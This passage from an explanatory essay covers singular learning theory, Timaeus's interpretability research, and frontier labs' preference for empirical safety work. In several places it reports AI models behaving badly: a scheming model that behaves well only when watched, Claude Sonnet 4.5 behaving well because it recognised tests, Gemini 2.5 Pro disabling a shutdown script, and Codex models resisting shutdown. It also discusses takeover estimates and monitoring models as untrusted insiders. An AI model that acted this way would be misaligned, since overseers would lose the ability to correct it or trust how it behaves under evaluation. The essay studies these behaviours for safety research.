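Neural networks break both assumptions. A simple example is the model $f(x)=abx$, which has two weights in a row. If the true slope is 1, the weights 1 and 1 fit perfectly, but so do 2 and 0.5, or $-4$ and $-0.25$. The data determine only the product $ab$, so the loss has a whole curve of lowest points. If the true slope is 0, the best settings form two lines, $a=0$ and $b=0$, which cross at the origin, where the loss surface is not shaped like a bowl. Larger networks have much more of this freedom. For instance,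 when the weight leading out of a neuron is zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the output.

Models that aren't regular are singular, and Watanabe found what should replace the parameter count. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac1\epsilon\big)^{m-1},$$

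where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and $m$, the multiplicity, is a smaller correction that equals 1 in simple cases.

With a single weight and the loss $w^2$, the loss is below $\epsilon$ when $|w|<\epsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. With the loss $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda=1/4$. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the first interval is 0.02 long and the second is 0.2, because $w^4$ is much flatter near its minimum. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A regular model with $d$ weights has $\lambda=d/2$, which is 1 for two weights, but the two-weight model with a slope of 1 has $\lambda=1/2$.

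Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, also interpret $\lambda$ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the weights precisely enough to halve an already small error. A network with a billion weights can therefore be simple in this sense if most of them need little description.

### When one solution replaces another

Watanabe's theory describes a Bayesian learner, which keeps every setting of the weights under consideration and gives each a probability. After $n$ examples, a setting's probability is proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average loss on those examples. To find the total for a region around a minimum $w^*$, note that settings whose loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum count almost fully, and settings well above that hardly count. The volume of the first group is about $n^{-\lambda}$.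 The region's share is therefore proportional to roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}n^{-\lambda}$, and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy formula:

$$F_n\approx n\,L_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n.$$

The terms left out grow more slowly than $\log n$. The learner concentrates on whichever region has the lowest $F_n$.

Suppose a simple solution has $\lambda=2$ and a loss 0.01 above the best possible, while an exact solution has no excess loss but $\lambda=5$. Measured from the best possible loss, their free energies are

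$$F_{\text{simple}}=0.01n+2\log n,\qquad F_{\text{exact}}=5\log n.$$

The two values are equal when $0.01n=3\log n$, near $n=2{,}325$. With 1,000 examples, the value is 23.8 for the simple solution and 34.5 for the exact one, so the odds favor the simple solution by about 45,000 to 1 if the omitted terms are equal. With 3,000 examples, the values are 46.0 and 40.0, and the odds favor the exact solution by about 400 to 1, so a gradual increase in data produces an abrupt switch between solutions.

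When two solutions have the same loss, they differ in this formula only in $\lambda$. A difference of 1 gives odds of $n$ to 1 in favour of the simpler solution, which has the lower $\lambda$. This case matters most for alignment because a well-behaved model and a reward-seeking one may have identical training losses. If somebody could measure both coefficients, the formula would predict which model a Bayesian learner favours, but that model need not be the well-behaved one. ARC's example of a human simulator that was simpler than the honest reporter would pose the same problem here if the simulator also had the lower $\lambda$.

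### Measuring the coefficient

Nobody can compute $V(\epsilon)$ for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues devised an estimate. A sampling program starts at the trained weights $w^*$ and wanders nearby. It takes gradient descent steps with random noise added, and a term that works like a spring pulls it back towards $w^*$. The estimate depends on how much the loss rises on average:

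$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big),\qquad p(w)\propto \exp\!\Big\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the spring, and $\beta$, usually set to $1/\log n$, controls how strongly sampling is weighted toward low losses. The result estimates the local learning coefficient (LLC), the value of $\lambda$ around one solution.

The one-weight examples show why this works. Here $t$ stands for $n\beta$, and we ignore the spring. If the sampler visits $w$ with probability proportional to $e^{-tw^2}$, the average of $w^2$ is $1/(2t)$, and multiplying by $t$ gives $1/2$. For $e^{-tw^4}$, the average of $w^4$ is $1/(4t)$, which gives $1/4$.

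Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. The exact LLC is known for these simplified networks. They also trained an image classifier under different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches of data and more momentum lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images. Engineers already used these settings because they tend to help.

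### Stages of development

Timaeus hoped to learn about networks by watching them develop during training, much as biologists learn about anatomy by watching an embryo grow. It called this approach developmental interpretability. Its researchers look for periods when the LLC rises or falls, separated by brief plateaus, and then try to find out what the network learned in each.

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The model had attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). The plateaus divided its training into five stages.

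| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use the position of each token |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look back at the previous token developed, while the LLC fell |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads completed a circuit for continuing repeated phrases |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

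Researchers at Anthropic had studied the induction circuit earlier. If a text contains "the cat" and later has "the" again, the circuit locates the first "the" and predicts the word that followed it, "cat".

A second network, with about 50,000 weights, had to work out an unknown linear rule from a few examples and apply it to a new input. It ignored the examples at first, then learned to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, its LLC fell, and it got better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones. The average loss improved steadily during these two stages, so it didn't reveal the decline on large inputs. Standard measures of the surface's curvature didn't show clear stage boundaries for this network either, although the LLC did.

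Hoogland and colleagues first drew the boundaries between stages, then looked for changes that matched them, using measures suited to each task. With enough measures, at least one will probably change during any long stretch of training. Similar divisions appeared in repeated runs, and finding no change in the last stage counts somewhat in the researchers' favour, but they say that a causal link between the geometry and the structure has yet to be established. The journal version of the paper replaced "drives" in the title with "and".

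A 2025 experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues, which Timaeus describes in its review of 2024, is a harder test of the theory. They trained transformers on linear rules and varied the number of different rules in the training data. Transformers trained on few rules memorised them, while those trained on many learned a general method that also works for new rules. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorisation. The free energy formula accounts for all three outcomes if memorising more rules requires a higher LLC, and the measurements showed that it does. The switch to memorisation is the same kind as the one near 2,325 examples, except that here more training leads to the solution that generalises worse.

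### Larger models and an outside test

At the start of 2025, Timaeus reported that it had extended its methods to models with billions of weights. It had feared that larger models would need far more samples, but a few hundred were often enough for consistent measurements. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Einar Urdshals and colleagues connected the LLC to compression. They extended the principle that the best model gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. A weight that can vary without raising the loss can be described with fewer digits, and they proved that, in a suitable code, the LLC determines part of the description's length. They studied models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

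Consistent measurements may still measure the wrong thing. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared the geometry of a one-billion-weight Pythia model with a mechanism they had identified independently. They gave the model strings of nested brackets and had it predict the next closing bracket. They removed components one by one and used other interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components out of 144. They then compared the circuit with measurements of the loss surface taken at 154 points in training.

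In the finished model, removing components with higher estimated LLCs tended to have a larger effect. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For brackets in ordinary text, where nobody had identified a circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16.

Changes during training were harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues found a typical correlation of 0.51 between changes in the curvature around a component and changes in its importance. The correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own importance with the median for all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared. Another measure, which counts how many directions the data constrain, was more specific to each component, but its correlation with the growing importance of components in the circuit was only 0.09.

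Their criticism of the sampler is relevant to the earlier results at this scale. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions. The resulting estimate describes a wide region of weights, whereas $\lambda$ is defined by behavior arbitrarily close to a minimum. When the pull back toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent such large moves, the samples reflected little except that pull.

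Ji and colleagues therefore confined their samples to a region where predictions hardly changed. There, terms beyond ordinary curvature contributed only about 0.03% of the estimate at one representative setting, so the difference between $w^2$ and $w^4$, one of the theory's more distinctive predictions, hardly affected the measurement. Flat directions still affected it, because curvature also shows which directions are flat. The count of constrained directions kept growing as the researchers made the measurement more sensitive, without settling on a single value. The test covered one model and one artificial task, but few other tests of SLT at this size have had an independently identified mechanism to compare with.

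### Susceptibilities and spectroscopy

A single LLC can show that something changed but not what. To get more detail, Garrett Baker and colleagues at Timaeus introduced susceptibilities in 2025. Physicists use the word for a material's response to a small push, such as the change in its magnetisation in a weak magnetic field. For a language model, the push is a slight increase in how often one token $y$ follows one context $x$ in the training data.

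Measuring the response doesn't require retraining. Let $\phi_C(w)$ be the rise in overall loss when only the weights of component $C$ vary, and $\ell_{xy}(w)$ the loss on predicting $y$ after $x$. The susceptibility of $C$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big],$$

with the covariance taken over the same kind of nearby samples as before. If disturbing an attention head damages one prediction much more than the average prediction, the covariance is large and positive, and $\chi$ is strongly negative. Each token in its context then has a list of such numbers, one for every head.

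Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed these lists for 780,000 tokens in a Pythia model with 14 million weights. They named the method after spectroscopy, in which chemists infer a molecule's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs. In their theory, two tokens get similar lists if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, so clusters of tokens with similar lists should correspond to patterns the model has learned. An algorithm found 510 such clusters. One contains "thus" and "therefore", another contains opening brackets after function names, and another contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions. The clusters stayed coherent in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights.

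The more usual way to find such patterns is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's activations with a small number of features. Half of the 510 clusters matched features that autoencoders had found in a Pythia model with 70 million weights. Two very different methods, applied to two models, found many of the same patterns, so these patterns are less likely to be artifacts of either method. The other clusters could be structure that the autoencoders missed, or groupings that have little importance in the model. The link between a cluster and a particular underlying pattern is also only a reasonable hypothesis, because the underlying patterns are defined by the true distribution of text, which nobody knows.

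*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) pursues the same idea with Turing machines, simple mathematical models of computers. This removes the uncertainty, because a Turing machine's internal structure is known exactly. The paper establishes cases in which the geometry of a loss function around such a machine encodes that structure. These cases show that the hypothesis can hold, though Turing machines are very different from the networks that need explaining.

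### Patterning

Susceptibilities predict how internal structure responds to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation backwards, from a desired structure to the data that would produce it. Let $dh$ be a small change in the weighting of the training data, $d\mu$ the resulting change in the measurements of structure, and $\chi$ the table of susceptibilities. Then

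$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh_{\text{opt}}=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}},$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of the table, which picks out the smallest change in the data that produces the desired effect. If no available change in the data affects a structure, the method can't reach it.

Their first target was the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight language model. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to identify the tokens most closely connected with the circuit, then trained 16 new models, four for each of four weightings of those tokens. Giving the tokens no weight almost completely prevented induction heads from forming, while doubling or quadrupling their weight made the heads form sooner. Models trained on the normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained on quadruple weight often had three. The intervention wasn't perfectly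 precise, because giving the tokens no weight also somewhat affected how the models handled numbers, parts of words and opening brackets.

Removing repeated phrases from the data is an obvious way to stop a model from learning about them. The second experiment is more informative, because the researchers had to choose between two solutions that fit the training data equally well. Small transformers learned to say whether a string of brackets was well formed. They could do this by checking that every bracket closes properly (Nested) or only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones (Equal-Count). Equal-Count accepts the string "))((" and Nested rejects it, so the researchers left strings of that kind out of the training data. Models following either rule scored perfectly in training, and the researchers then used the excluded strings to see which rule each model had learned.

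Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two kinds of string that should affect the LLCs of the two solutions differently. "Almost nested" strings would be correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have one extra pair of brackets, and the running count of closing brackets exceeds that of opening brackets for more of their length. Both rules reject both kinds. The researchers added each kind to the data separately and trained 100 models per dataset.

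| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

An accuracy of 1 would mean that every model had learned to check nesting. As intended, the "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of the Nested solution and left that of Equal-Count nearly unchanged. With these strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. With the "almost equal" strings, more models learned Nested, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet had meant to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and much further for Nested. They suspect that the change in the data was too large for a theory of infinitesimal changes.

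This is the best evidence so far for Timaeus's full claim that training data shapes a model's geometry, which in turn shapes its behaviour in cases that training excluded. The researchers changed what models did on the excluded strings without training on any of them. A developer would want to do something similar with a model that behaves well only when observed.

But the researchers selected the data using known examples of models that followed each rule. A developer worried about scheming would need known examples of a scheming model and an aligned one. If she could already tell them apart reliably, much of her problem would be solved. Moving models towards the rule people would probably want was also harder, and worked only in part. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the connection between their measurements and safety properties needs further study.

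Influence functions, an older method, estimate how individual training examples affect a model's predictions. Patterning is similar but targets a measure of the model's internal structure, so in principle it could distinguish models whose predictions agree on every available test. It requires a lot of computation, and the largest model in the *Patterning* experiments had 3 million weights.

Later work has moved to other settings. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies percolation, the question of whether randomly filled sites join into a connected path. It uses susceptibilities to predict which training examples would help a network learn to generate connected patterns. Training on more of those examples sped up learning, and training on fewer slowed it.

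In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Murfet turn to a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. Reward models can pick up biases, such as a preference for long answers, and any model trained on their scores may learn to exploit those biases. They diagnose the bias with susceptibilities, reweight the pairs of answers the reward model learned from, and train it again. According to Ji and colleagues, the reward model had 9 billion weights. A reward model is a more realistic target than a bracket checker. People can state in advance what an unbiased reward model should ignore, but few could do the same for an unknown goal inside a capable model.

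### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Watanabe proved his theorems for Bayesian learners, but gradient descent follows one path from a random starting point and may never reach the region a Bayesian learner would prefer. Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between the two kinds of learning as a hypothesis. They cite experiments from 2021 in support, and argue that their own results add to the evidence because data changes chosen with Bayesian mathematics had the predicted effects under ordinary training. An earlier study of small networks also found that both kinds of learning went through sudden transitions visible in the LLC.

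The theory doesn't fully explain even the results that seem to match it well. In its standard transition, the learner moves to a solution with lower loss and a higher $\lambda$, as in the worked example. Hoogland and colleagues saw stages in which the LLC fell, and they call a full theoretical account of those stages an open problem. A fall in $\lambda$ at constant loss lowers the free energy, so the observation is compatible with the formula, but the formula doesn't explain why $\lambda$ would fall at that point in training.

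In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse raised a different objection, that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A Bayesian learner may well favour solutions with a low $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ depends on how the model stores its functions, and a function that is easy to store needn't predict new data well.

Two tiny models illustrate the problem. Both can represent any straight line:

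$$f_1(x)=a^3+bx,\qquad f_2(x)=a+b^3x.$$

With squared error as the loss, a typical line has $\lambda=1$ in either model. In the first, a line through the origin has $a=0$, and the loss near that point rises only as $a^6$, so $\lambda$ drops to $1/6+1/2=2/3$. In the second, horizontal lines have $\lambda=2/3$. The theory is right about both models, but they have opposite biases, and the theory doesn't determine which bias suits the world. To explain why neural networks generalise, somebody would have to show that the functions with low $\lambda$ in those networks are the ones needed to fit real data.

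Skalse's example in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* was a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree up to four. One reader replied that it wasn't obvious which functions had the lower learning coefficient in that model, so one couldn't yet say which were simpler under the theory. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, accepted a gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently provides. But he thought Skalse's preferred explanation of generalisation was a study of how singular models learn, and could therefore count as part of the theory.

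Foré may be right about the label, but Skalse's main point still holds because the free energy formula takes $\lambda$ as an input. Timaeus has in effect responded by measuring $\lambda$ in actual networks, and the experiments on brackets and linear rules show that these measurements can help explain which solution a network learns. But $\lambda$ can only be measured in a trained network. To say anything about a model before training, theorists would need to derive $\lambda$, or at least predict how it changes with scale.

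Another objection is that the formula becomes exact only as the amount of data $n$ goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that for large networks the error at a finite $n$ can be enormous, perhaps exponential in something like the number of weights. The exact result also requires perfectly flat directions, which real networks may not have. With the loss $w^4+0.0001w^2$, for example, the first term dominates at tolerances well above $10^{-8}$, and the volume shrinks as though $\lambda$ were $1/4$. Far below that, the second term dominates and $\lambda$ takes its limiting value of $1/2$. A learner with a million examples would behave more as if $\lambda$ were $1/4$. Ji and colleagues' count, which kept growing with the sensitivity of the measurement, looks like the same difficulty in a real language model. This suggests that researchers should report an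 effective complexity at a stated scale instead of a single $\lambda$.

Other theorists are interested in the approach but do not treat it as the leading candidate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which argues broadly for a mechanics of learning, counts developmental interpretability among several efforts towards the same goal. It notes that the SLT researchers use different tools and suggests the groups could borrow from one another.

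### Use by AI developers

It isn't publicly clear whether anyone at a frontier lab uses these methods. Timaeus includes outreach to the labs in its mission, but its review of 2024 names no lab as a user. Labs may test such tools without announcing it, and the estimator is simple enough for them to run on their models without help.

Timaeus named one partner, UK AISI, with which it planned two projects. One would use SLT to tell whether a model passed an evaluation by memorising answers or by a method that generalises. The other would look for limits on how far a thief could compress a model's weights to smuggle them out. In early 2025, Timaeus hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements on current frontier models within 6 to 12 months. The 9-billion-weight reward model came more than a year and a half later, by which time some of its researchers had joined Resolution. The model is a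 type of component that labs use, but it is much smaller than a frontier model.

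## Why frontier labs favour work on current models

The frontier labs do most of their safety research on current models. They argue in published work that researchers can find out when they are wrong by working with real systems, and that a method developers may need soon has to fit the way they already train models. Theorists who have stayed outside the labs instead attribute this focus to urgent work, which they say takes up everyone's time, including that of people who joined a lab to do something else. If the labs' scientific argument is right, they would not return to theory even if they had less urgent work.

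### The labs' reasons

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that progress in science and engineering usually needs constant checks against reality, which for AI safety mostly means training models and testing them. It said there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies to survey "from the armchair alone", and that people who try may focus on a problem that never arises and miss a large one that does. Anthropic still saw a place for theory, and thought good experiments often make better theory possible.

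Anthropic also argued that the experiments need very large models. Some dangers may appear only in models near human level, and some safety methods, such as debate, don't work on small models. Researchers also have to see how a method changes as models grow, because the systems that worry them don't exist yet. Anthropic said a major reason for founding the company was that this research needs an organisation that can work with very large models. People who join it to work on safety have therefore probably already accepted much of the argument for experiments.

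Anthropic acknowledged that this strategy could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It was also unsure how hard safety would be, so it planned for several possibilities. It thought its research could make the most difference if the problem was moderately hard. If the problem was practically insoluble, its job would be to collect evidence of that and warn others.

The statement is more than three years old, and Anthropic said at the time that its plans were short-term bets it was ready to change. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote an essay calling the work of finding out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance". ARC and Timaeus would agree with him about the goal.

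Time matters more in Google DeepMind's argument. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) grant that some approaches could give stronger and more general theoretical guarantees, but say it is unclear whether these approaches will be ready in time. (They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.) They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, which the company could put in place quickly if necessary, and they concentrate on measures that fit easily into current training methods.

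Each new model also needs its own safety work. Google DeepMind, for example, tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, and adds protections if it could. A theorem about future systems would not replace those tests.

Shah and colleagues rely on an assumption they call continuity, that general capabilities will not leap ahead while computing power and research effort rise gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time. If the assumption holds, developers can test their methods on each generation of models and notice when one stops working. The methods need to handle only the capabilities that might plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, so Shah and colleagues leave the new risks of superintelligence for later.

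This answers MIRI and ARC, who wanted the theory early because they feared there would be no second attempt. But capabilities can rise smoothly while behaviour changes suddenly. A scheming model might behave well through many generations of tests, then stop when a small gain in ability made it likely to succeed. As a second line of defence in such cases, Shah and colleagues would treat the model as an untrusted insider, monitoring it and restricting its access so that it could do little harm even if it was misaligned. Whether that is enough depends on how long people and their monitoring tools can keep up with the model.

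### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025) describes the best-documented case of a lab team dropping a long-term goal. Neel Nanda's team had hoped to completely reverse-engineer the algorithms that neural networks run. This work was experimental rather than theoretical in the narrow sense, but Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), calls the most ambitious research of this kind "quite similar" to ARC's agenda and thinks people should judge both the same way. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, had already reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead.

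The team was disappointed by its own progress and everyone else's. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and judged them by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody could tell from a score what the method could do.

The team learned more by testing the features on specific tasks. It had predicted that a detector built from them would work better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove unwanted knowledge from models also went poorly. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of whether it knows facts about a particular person, but the team decided that this did not justify the effort the field was putting into them.

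Full reverse-engineering faced other obstacles. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the experiment doesn't clearly show what the disabled part did. Most existing techniques also work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which is large models reasoning at length and using tools.

Meanwhile, current models had become more interesting to study. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that tracked this recognition. When the team subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

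Google DeepMind uses the case to argue that researchers can do something important with only a partial understanding of a model. It also mentions that the direction Lindsey's team subtracted might have contained ideas related to misbehaviour, in which case removing it could have caused some of the 8%. The team doesn't believe this happened.

The team now chooses a goal that matters for AGI safety, then finds a task on today's models that shows whether the research is getting closer to it. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before they look for such a task. They try the simplest techniques first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded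 that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Nanda's team could only guess why, because it had no access to those models' internals. The simple fix had worked on one model, but that gave no reason to expect it to work on another.

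By these standards, most of the work at ARC and Timaeus is at a disadvantage. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doesn't consider toy models or tiny language models good places to explore, because findings there may be quirks that don't carry over. The team accepts that such projects can be excellent, but wants a more convincing link to safety before it backs one. It says it would be delighted if singular learning theory produced a complicated method that demonstrably worked. Long-horizon theory usually can't offer such a demonstration until years after the research is funded.

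The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives special weight to the chance that AGI arrives in two to five. But it says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks long-term progress is generally made up of shorter steps. It denies that it changed its approach to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it has a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check this, but the team recommends the same approach to academics, who have no products to release, and credits people outside the companies with arguing for it earlier.

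### Objections to the pragmatic approach

Team members disagreed about how much undirected research to keep. They agreed that some researchers in the field should do it, but expected too many to choose it because they enjoy it.

One commenter objected that asking for results within ten years discourages the discoveries that matter most, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before developing them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller improvements. On this view, methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one could know beforehand that they would.

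The first commenter thought people should try to know beforehand, and that relying on the other methods meant hoping to get lucky. Resolution's founders have a similar aim. The two sides may therefore agree about what a method can do but disagree about whether it is good enough.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a reader who had been sceptical of the field for years welcomed the change and called the outcome foreseeable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the change, arguing that researchers who study a model's insides have to do extra work but compete with simpler methods that don't require it, so the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they produce any understanding.

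Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, another frontier lab, also dissented, though he was giving only his own opinion. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that some possibilities, such as scheming, are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment gives a few possibly misleading clues. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks that people who understand why a method works are more likely to get a warning before it fails.

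Gao disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can test a proposed circuit, for example, by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models built to be easier to understand. By the strictest measures he knows of, every existing technique still scores zero.

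A commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind, and that any answer about it might be wrong because of some structure nobody had examined. The commenter thought good heuristic arguments might help, but had become less optimistic about them, partly because networks compensate when parts of them are disabled. The limits of human memory don't affect ARC, because its explanations are for a computer to use, but ARC still has to find those explanations.

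### How theorists explain the labs' choices

Resolution's founders admit that joining a lab would have given them easier access to models, better security and a view of how the companies train them. One of their two reasons for staying independent was that their research might turn up only obstacles, and "we might need to yell". They expect that to be easier from outside a lab.

Anthropic had assigned itself a similar duty in 2023, so the disagreement is about whether a company can carry it out. A lab that warned of danger would be publishing evidence against its own product. Its staff would have the best access to that evidence but more to lose than an outsider who gave the same warning.

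The founders' other reason was that they thought safety research at the labs had "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They call most of the labs' approaches reactive, meaning that the methods work but don't show when they will fail. They think a researcher can find urgent work hard to resist even when a lab has promised them freedom to try something else.

The founders have inside knowledge of the labs through Irving, but they give no figures, and they were explaining why people should join a new organisation. They also expect the same pull towards work on current models at Resolution, and hope to limit it by making a variety of projects part of the culture from the start. Resolution has no AI product to release, so if the pull can arise there too, product cycles are only part of the explanation, and the rest is the belief that dangerous AI may be close.

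Resolution sees too little theory in safety research at the labs, while Nanda's team sees too much undirected science in interpretability as a whole, including at universities, though it admits that the balance is hard to judge. Both views could be right, since labs could be short of theory while the wider field has plenty of curiosity-driven experiments.

Christiano's complaint is about the whole safety community, which he thinks undervalues work like ARC's. In *Returning to ARC* he sorts the large majority of current alignment research into three categories:

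- Understanding and shaping generalisation: researchers adjust training so that good behaviour is more likely to carry over. All of this could fail together if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up.

- Preventing malicious behaviour: researchers monitor and restrain models, or remove incentives to take over. Even optimists expect this to stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out to them.

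- Detecting misalignment: researchers build better tests and look for warning signs inside models. A warning helps only if developers have a good response to it.

He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over.

One commenter said that these categories leave out most of what the labs call alignment. As far as the commenter could tell, this work is mostly building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour, along with projects such as Anthropic's constitution for its models. The commenter saw little sign that any of it could work on much more powerful systems, and said that recent security incidents had happened at similar rates across companies even though some invested far more in alignment than others.

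Christiano replied that he does count adjusting training environments as an existing technique and is more hopeful about it. The commenter answered that a category this broad would include nearly all machine learning research. This affects any attempt to measure the labs' priorities, because a lab could report a large alignment staff, most of whom spend their time making the next model behave acceptably.

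Another reader thought ARC's plan belonged in the first category, since ARC also wants to predict and improve generalisation. Christiano accepted this as a fair description, but said that ARC's methods should work even if training always produces models that game it, whereas the other approaches in that category depend on finding some adjustment that prevents this without making the model much less useful.

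He also thinks it fairly likely that AI takes over because developers apply existing methods badly, even though those methods could work in principle. He conceded that this is one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. A lab's leaders could accept all his estimates and still put nearly everyone to work on current models.

### No time, no support or no takers

A lab might end up with little long-horizon theory for any of three reasons, each of which would leave different evidence. Its researchers might have no time for theory because releases keep interrupting them. Its leaders might refuse to support theory because they think it is unpromising. Or theorists might not want the jobs because they prefer to be independent.

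| Cause | Expected staffing | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| No time | The lab hires theorists, then moves them to tests and fixes before a release | Projects start and stall, and recover when a team is protected from release work |
| No support | The lab opens few theory posts, even in quiet periods | Little theory at any time, until a method proves itself on a real model |
| No takers | Posts stay empty, or theorists leave although managers support them | Little theory in-house, but money or collaboration for outside groups |

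These causes would be easier to tell apart with records of which researchers a lab reassigned, which projects it closed and why, and who turned down its offers, but labs seldom publish such records. A count of published papers would not help, because all three causes would lead to little theory from inside the labs. A large, stable theory group at a lab would be evidence against all three as general explanations.

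The published statements best fit the explanation that long-horizon theory lacks support. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both argue for experiments on grounds that would still apply without release dates. MIRI's history also fits this explanation, since it had no products and still parted with its Agent Foundations team. But companies are more likely to publish a scientific reason than to admit that their staff are too busy, so their statements probably understate the effect of release schedules.

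The causes can also reinforce one another. Researchers who spend the weeks before a release repairing tests will see daily how useful quick methods are, and may come to prefer them on the merits. If they then hire people who agree, theorists will expect little support and look elsewhere. Resolution's founders turned down the labs partly because they expected to have no time for theory there, but their decision would appear in a survey of unfilled posts as a lack of willing candidates.

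The remedy depends on which cause is strongest. A lab whose theorists keep getting pulled onto release work could exempt a small team from it. If a lab's leaders doubt the research itself, that would change little, and a convincing result on a real model would help more. If good theorists won't join a company on any terms, the company could still give them money and access to its models.

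## How much long-horizon theory frontier labs have done

Frontier labs have done some long-horizon theory. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018 and justified it with complexity theory, and Google DeepMind has published theorems about agents for years. But theory appears to be a small part of the labs' safety research, and some of the researchers who worked on it have left.

### Counting papers and people

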